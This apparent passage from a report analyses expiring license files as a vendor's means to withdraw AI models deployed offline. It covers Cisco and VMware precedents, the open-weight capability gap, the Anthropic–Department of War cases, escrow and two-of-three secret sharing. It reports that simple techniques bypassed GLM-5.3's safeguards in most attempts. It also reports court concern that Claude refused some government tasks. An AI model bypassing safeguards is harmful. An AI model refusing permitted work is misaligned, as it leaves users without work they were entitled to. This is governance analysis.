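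Cisco's *Prerequisites for Universal Permanent License Reservation* requires customers to get approval for a permanent license through their account representative. They must also buy enough standard licenses and subscriptions to cover every device and feature they will use, and get separate clearance for export-controlled strong encryption. Cisco therefore checks the customer once, at the start. If a subscription later runs out, the permanent license presumably keeps working, and Cisco has to rely on the contract.

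Cisco cannot take back a universal permanent license without the customer's help. The administrator returns the license through the firewall's management system, which makes the firewall unlicensed and produces a return code, and then enters the code on Cisco's website. If the administrator skips a step, Cisco's records still list the license as in use and nobody can use it elsewhere, according to Cisco's *Deactivate and Return a Universal Permanent License*. An AI vendor that issued such licenses would be unable to withdraw a model from a customer who objected.

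A permanent license doesn't remove every risk of a stoppage either. Cisco's *Troubleshooting UPLR* tells customers to return the license before they reinstall the management system, and to ask support to release it when they send back faulty hardware. If a machine crashes without warning, the customer can't return the license first. In *ISE PLR generation issue*, on Cisco's forum, James332255 described an air-gapped virtual machine with a permanent license that had crashed and needed rebuilding. A couple of months later it was still running on an evaluation license because attempts to generate a new reservation code had failed. This is one customer's account, but binding licenses to devices makes such trouble fairly likely.

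Cisco hasn't moved steadily toward permanent licenses. For ISE, the product in that forum post, Cisco now lists a local license server and Specific License Reservation as the options for air-gapped networks, with no universal permanent license. A newer licensing system for some of its network devices offers neither a universal permanent license nor Specific License Reservation for new installations. Cisco has less need of special licenses for isolated sites on those devices because the newer system drops registration and the 30-day check-in and supports disconnected networks by default, though customers still have to report their use.

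Enforcement is generally mild. Cisco writes that most products take no action when they lack authorization, and that a few restrict adding new functions. This is less risky for Cisco than it would be for an AI vendor, because Cisco has usually sold the customer a physical device, and a customer with a perpetual license who stops paying for support gets no more updates. By contrast, someone who keeps a copy of a model's weights has the whole product.

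Broadcom has moved in the opposite direction with VMware Cloud Foundation 9, which replaces the old 25-character license keys with a subscription file that customers have to keep renewing. But it turns off enforcement of the end date for approved sites that can't let any file out. A strict renewal policy seems to need an exception for the most isolated customers, and with AI models those would include some of the customers the vendor most wants to control.

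### Offline terms from AI vendors

AI vendors publish few offline license terms, mostly for speech, language and robotics software. Microsoft's containers run for a year, Speechmatics' sample license for two years and PickNik's offline file for about six months. These terms are at the longer end compared with 30 days at F5 and 180 at VMware. Google has published no term for air-gapped Gemini, and vendors may agree to quite different terms in private contracts.

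The one-year term suits Microsoft's billing because customers pay the full price at the start. They can add units during the year but can't change the plan. Since they have already paid, issuing license files monthly would do little to enforce payment. The plan renews automatically unless the customer turns this off, but renewal doesn't deliver a new license file to a disconnected network. A customer could presumably pay for a second year and still be unable to start the container because the new file hasn't been copied over.

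PickNik sets the license term separately from the offline permission. A license can be annual or perpetual, but the offline file lasts six months by default in either case. A developer's license stops about an hour after it loses contact with the server. "Perpetual" in a price list may describe the customer's right to use the software and not the date in the file, so a buyer with an air-gapped machine should ask about both.

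### How long the weights need protecting

A vendor could also base the license term on how long a stolen or withdrawn model would give someone an advantage. That advantage shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and counted the days since a public closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models had trailed by roughly two to six months at launch, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day.

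In cybersecurity the gap is wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), an October comparison by the research group Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about where the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar gap for slightly older models of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

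A one-year license can outlast the lead it is meant to protect. Suppose a vendor delivers a new frontier model on its release day and open-weight models need 200 days to match its cyber skills. If the vendor wants to withdraw the model during those 200 days, a one-year license is no better than a perpetual one. By the time it expires, the lead has gone and there is less to protect. A 90-day license would expire twice during the lead, on days 90 and 180.

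The lead may be even shorter at an air-gapped site, because a model that arrives four months after release has already lost part of it. The thief's alternative also gets cheaper to run. Stolen frontier weights might need an eight-GPU server, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

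But the gap is a poor guide to a key's term for other reasons too. It describes past releases, and the next release depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their weights. Raschka notes that labs may also have had stronger private models earlier, and a vendor might install one of those at a government site. The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure may be closer to what a customer would notice.

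A model that matches an old score can still do harm. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but Epoch AI's results also suggest that GLM-5.3 is capable. Withdrawing a closed model of the same ability would do little to stop an attacker who can download GLM-5.3.

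A vendor may want an end date for reasons unrelated to its lead over open-weight models. It may want to stop the use of a faulty model, since a hospital's model that gives wrong drug doses is just as dangerous after an open-weight rival appears. It may also want to collect its fee or keep a competitor from studying the weights. A one-year key still has some value for safety and for collecting the fee, but no end date can keep a competitor from studying weights that have leaked.

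A vendor could sensibly lengthen the license term as the model ages, for example from 90 days in the first year after release to one year after that. The vendor would keep close control while the model is unusual, and the customer would know to expect less paperwork later. A perpetual license for an old version might eventually be reasonable, if the vendor is willing to give up the ability to recall it for a fault.

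### Overlaps, grace periods and spare licenses

A vendor can overlap license terms to reduce stoppages without making the terms very long. For example, it might issue a 90-day license every 60 days. A site that misses one renewal then has 30 days to try again, which is just enough for the hospital's 28-day procedure.

If each attempt fails independently with a chance of 0.5 percent, the 200 sites have

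200 × (365 / 60) × 0.005² ≈ 0.03 stoppages per year

or one in about 33 years, compared with four a year for 90-day terms without an overlap. The average overrun rises from 45 days to 60, because a withdrawn copy always has between 30 and 90 days left. Each site also has to renew six times a year instead of four.

The assumption that renewal attempts fail independently is doubtful. A renewal that fails because the only trained administrator is on long-term leave may well fail again three weeks later. If half of the second attempts fail, there are about three stoppages a year, and the extra renewals achieve very little. The overlap works only if somebody notices the first failure and changes something before the next attempt. Cisco's certificate warnings are a simple example of how to alert staff. They begin 60 days before expiry and come weekly in the last month, daily in the last week and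 hourly on the final day. A disconnected machine can show the same warnings without the vendor's help.

The same arithmetic applies to a grace period. A 60-day license with 30 days of grace lasts as long as a 90-day license renewed every 60 days. The difference is that a customer in the grace period is formally late, so the program can display an urgent warning and the next request can report the delay. A long grace period defeats the purpose of the end date. HashiCorp's ten-year grace period, added to a one-year license, would give an average overrun of about ten and a half years. A grace period should allow one more renewal attempt, perhaps two, and anything longer is effectively a longer license term.

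Issuing several licenses in advance is the weakest of these compromises if the vendor cares about withdrawal, because four quarterly licenses on one disk let a site keep running the model as long after withdrawal as a one-year license would. If an administrator has to load each license, they could also still forget to do so every quarter.

A single spare is more useful. The vendor could supply one 30-day license in a sealed envelope, for use if a renewal fails, and replace it after the next successful renewal. A customer whose license the vendor refuses to renew will open the envelope too, so the vendor has to include those 30 days in the overrun from the start, which makes it 75 days instead of 45 for a 90-day term. In return, a hospital that misses a deadline can take the spare from its safe and keep using the model. Each used spare also records a failed renewal, so after a few years the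 vendor could measure p and use it to set its terms.

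## Expiry as a vendor's power to switch a model off

If the vendor refuses to sign license 5, the hospital's machine shuts the model down when license 4 expires, so the vendor needs no network link and sends no command. A customer might reasonably call this a kill switch, though it differs from a remote one in several ways.

If a vendor refuses a renewal, the model stops on a date that both sides have known since the vendor signed the last license. The vendor can't bring that date forward, so it can't decide to stop the model during a particular emergency. A remote kill switch would allow that, because its command crosses a network and takes effect within seconds, perhaps in the middle of a task. With an expiring license, the customer has weeks or months to find another model, negotiate, go to court or attack the machine.

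A model with a kill switch keeps running if the stop command gets lost, whereas a model with an expiry date stops if its renewal gets lost. The main danger of a kill switch is therefore that a stranger learns to send the command. With an expiry date, the main danger is that the vendor goes bankrupt or a border closes and the model stops, even if everyone involved wants it to keep running.

A vendor that refuses to renew can also argue that it has done nothing to the customer's machine and only declined new business. That argument is weak if the customer has paid for three years and the 90-day license files are just the way the vendor delivers what was bought. The contract should state whether the vendor owes the customer each renewal or may refuse.

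### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, two American courts considered whether an AI vendor could shut down a model on a customer's closed network. Anthropic had supplied special versions of its Claude models to the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, through partner companies. Its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and on 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which excluded it from defense work.

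The Department's case began with a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, that it had "no back door or remote kill switch". According to the brief, Anthropic's staff could not log into a Department system to change or stop a running model, or see how the Department used it. The brief added that any cleared Anthropic engineers who worked on a deployed model would do so with the Department's permission and under its supervision.

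The government gradually dropped its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude off, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or even shut it off before or during an operation. Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Department's "true concern". Their remaining worry was that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly sabotaged.

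Lin found little support for that either. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software but has to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to install it. The government did not claim that its audit of the existing models had found any malicious changes. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. Lin also ruled that the law in question was aimed at covert sabotage, not at open disagreement over contract terms.

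The appeals court reached the opposite result on the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, which had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Department unsure that the model would perform as needed. On the free speech claim, the majority held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

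The majority's reasons therefore apply even if Anthropic has no access after delivery, because a model can fail its user by refusing a task without anyone at the vendor acting that day. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The two judges in the majority had raised a similar point at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried about an unpredictable model and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

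Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing she said there was no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". If a vendor must intend harm to be a supply chain risk, an honest vendor's restrictions don't make it one, however much control it has.

There is less evidence about refusals than the majority's summary might suggest. Lin describes one case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. But the majority's general point doesn't depend on malice, because an army that relies on a model has to know which requests it will refuse.

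On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

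### If Claude had needed a renewal

None of Anthropic's brief, Lin's order or the majority's summary of its reasons mentions a license file, an expiring key or an end date on the model itself. The brief discusses renewal once, where Anthropic suggested that the Department could simply have declined to renew its contracts.

Anthropic wrote that it had no means of disabling Claude "under existing arrangements". A 90-day license would have changed that argument a good deal. Anthropic could still have said truthfully that it had no remote kill switch, but it could have stopped the model by letting the license expire.

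On 27 February, Hegseth ordered the military to phase out Claude within six months, with Anthropic continuing to provide its services in the meantime. A 90-day license for Claude would have expired by 28 May at the latest. To use the full six months, the Department would have needed at least one renewal, and probably two, from a company it had just called a threat to national security. With a one-year license and a random renewal date, the chance of needing a renewal would still have been about even.

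The wording of the two laws might also matter to a vendor whose licenses expire. The law in Lin's case concerns what "an adversary" may do to sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the appeal covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. A vendor that withheld a renewal to win a contract dispute would arguably come closer to the second description than Anthropic did. The vendor could respond that the end date was in the contract from the start and that it hid nothing. Neither court had to decide this, but a vendor selling to the US military would be wise to ask a lawyer before adding an expiry date.

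### A recall that lasts 19 days

A vendor may also stop renewals because its own government orders it to. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Unlike a hosted model, an offline copy would have kept running until its license expired.

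Suppose that 200 air-gapped sites had been running those two models, with end dates spread evenly over the year. In 19 days, the number of licenses that run out is

200 × 19 / 90 ≈ 42 with 90-day terms

200 × 19 / 365 ≈ 10 with one-year terms

Most of these sites wouldn't have stopped, though. On the hospital's safe schedule, the vendor signs each new license about 35 days before the old one ends, so a site whose license ended in late June would already have received its replacement in May. The recall could have stopped almost no site on that schedule while it was in force. The sites at risk would have been those waiting for a signature when the order came. Their licenses would have ended from 17 July onward, after the recall was over, and a few might have stopped because they missed the last maintenance date before expiry while they scanned and approved the late file.

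A permanent order would eventually have taken effect at every site that kept to its license. A license signed on 11 June could have run until 14 October with a 90-day term, or until mid-July 2027 with a one-year term. Expiry is therefore a reasonable way to retire a model for good but a poor way to pause one for a few weeks. If the danger is urgent, the vendor or the government has to ask the customer to switch the model off.

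### The case against an end date

The customer's main argument against expiry is continuity. A war, an epidemic or a flood can block the courier who carries the renewal just when the customer needs the model most. Customers can renew early and keep spare licenses, as the hospital does, but a long enough crisis will use up any reserve.

An expiry date also gives the vendor's government power over customers abroad. The June order shows that the US government can make an American company withdraw a model within a day. Singapore's government agencies were among the early adopters of on-premises Gemini, and if Google put an expiring license on their copies, every renewal would depend on American permission. A dispute over trade or foreign policy could then interrupt work at a hospital or ministry even if neither the vendor nor the customer wanted that. Buying models from two countries would help,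 at some cost, and so would keeping an open-weight model ready as a fallback.

Near the end of a term, the vendor could threaten not to renew the license unless the customer accepts a higher price or a new restriction, and a customer that has built its work around the model may have to agree. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal, was writing about usage restrictions, but the objection applies more strongly to a license that the vendor has to renew. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Department.

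How serious the threat is depends on the customer. In the February talks, the Department set a deadline, and Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions. An army with that kind of power can probably get a renewal from a domestic vendor, but a hospital can't, and it may have no staff who could move it to another model in 90 days.

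### The case for an end date

The vendor's best argument for expiry is that somebody may need to withdraw the model. A deployed model doesn't change, so a flaw that researchers find in March is still there in December unless the customer installs a replacement. An end date stops the model even if the customer ignores the vendor's warning, and it gives a busy administrator a reason to act on that warning.

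An end date can also help a vendor enforce its terms of use. Lin describes Anthropic's restrictions as "a purely contractual limit", which the company could not enforce technically and had no direct means of monitoring. With an expiring license, a vendor that learned of a serious breach could refuse the next renewal instead of spending years in court. But the vendor would probably have to learn of the breach from a journalist or a whistleblower, because token totals in a renewal request don't show whether a ministry used the model to translate letters or to track dissidents.

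The benefit of being able to stop misuse is hard to separate from the coercion that customers fear. A vendor that can stop a customer from using its model for illegal surveillance can also stop a legal use that it dislikes. The disagreement is about who should judge which uses are acceptable, and changing the length of the license doesn't settle it.

Expiry's least controversial benefit is that it stops forgotten copies. Large organizations lose track of test machines, old backups and servers in storerooms. In March 2026, the Department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, which meant finding them first. If each copy had needed renewal, an unlisted one would have stopped working the next time somebody used it after its end date. This would have helped the Department, even while Anthropic was suing it.

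### Renewals in escrow

The vendor and the customer can also share control over renewals. Companies that buy software sometimes ask the vendor to deposit the source code with an escrow agent, a neutral party that gives it to the buyer if the vendor goes out of business. A vendor could deposit license renewals in the same way.

The vendor has to choose carefully what to deposit with the agent. The data key would let the customer decrypt the weights permanently, and the vendor's signing key would let the agent issue licenses to anyone. A safer deposit is a set of finished renewals, each for one machine and one period, with the wrapping key encrypted for that machine. Four quarterly renewals for each of 200 sites make 800 small files. The vendor has to replace them if a software update changes the fingerprint that the wrapping key depends on.

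The contract then has to list the events that allow a release. Bankruptcy is easy to verify. Allowing a release when the vendor has not answered for 30 days is useful in a crisis, but it weakens the vendor's power to stop a model by doing nothing, because the vendor now has to send the agent an objection. If the vendor objects on safety grounds and the customer calls this a pretext, the agent must decide or wait for a court. This gives a good deal of power to the agent and to the government of the country where it works. An agent in the United States could have been subject to the same export order as the vendor, while one in the customer's country might release the files on its government's orders.

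### Two approvals out of three

The vendor could instead share control of renewals with the customer and an independent body, such as a safety institute. The machine would accept a license only if at least two of the three had signed it. They would also have to split the next wrapping key, because a signed license can't open the model without it, and a vendor that held the key alone could still block renewal.

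A standard method, called secret sharing, hides a number S as the starting point of a straight line. Choose a random slope a, and give the three parties the points

f(1) = S + a, f(2) = S + 2a, f(3) = S + 3a

With S = 42 and a = 17, the shares are 59, 76 and 93. Any two points determine the line, so the first two parties can calculate

S = 2 × 59 − 76 = 42

while a party with only one share can't, since it doesn't know the slope. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing at all about S. The vendor could prepare a fresh S for each future term and distribute the shares in advance. It must then erase its own copy, or it could still release the key alone, though the machine would refuse a license without a second signature.

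If k of n parties must approve, then k can renew the model and n − k + 1 can stop it by refusing. When two of three must approve, no single party can renew or stop the model alone. The customer will nearly always want to renew, so when the vendor refuses, the independent body decides. If the rule requires both the vendor and the independent body to approve, either of them can stop the model. That may suit a very dangerous model, but the customer then has to worry about a refusal from either party.

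The choice also affects reliability. Suppose the vendor and the independent body are each unreachable in 5 percent of crises, independently of each other. A customer that needs only one of them fails to get its renewal in 0.05², or 0.25 percent, of crises, compared with 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, for a customer that needs both. The first figure is too low if the vendor and the body are in the same country, since one war or government order could affect both.

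### An extension in the customer's hands

The vendor could let the customer extend an expired license in an emergency without asking anyone. Two named officials might enter their own codes, after which the protected program would add 14 days. It would allow this only once per license, and would raise a monotonic counter in the security chip so that restoring a backup can't make the extension available again. The program would also sign a record of the officials' names and their reason, which would go to the vendor with the next renewal request.

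This is like keeping a spare license in a safe, except that the customer's own officials have to take responsibility by name. With a 90-day license, the extra 14 days raise the average wait for a withdrawal from 45 days to 59. If the vendor has refused to renew, it may never see the record, because the customer has no reason to send another request. A regulator or court could still ask for it.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | Who gains power |
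|---|---|---|
| Vendor signs alone | The vendor | The vendor and its government |
| Renewals in escrow | The vendor, if the agent or a court accepts its reason | The escrow agent and its government |
| Two approvals out of three | Any two parties that refuse | The independent body, in a dispute |
| Emergency extension | The vendor, 14 days later | The customer, briefly |

A hospital might combine the arrangements, using an emergency extension if a courier is late and escrow if the vendor goes bankrupt, since neither event requires anyone to judge whether the model is safe. But if the vendor refused to renew because the model had been giving wrong drug doses, the extension would still let the hospital run it for another two weeks, though two hospital officials would have to sign for the decision.
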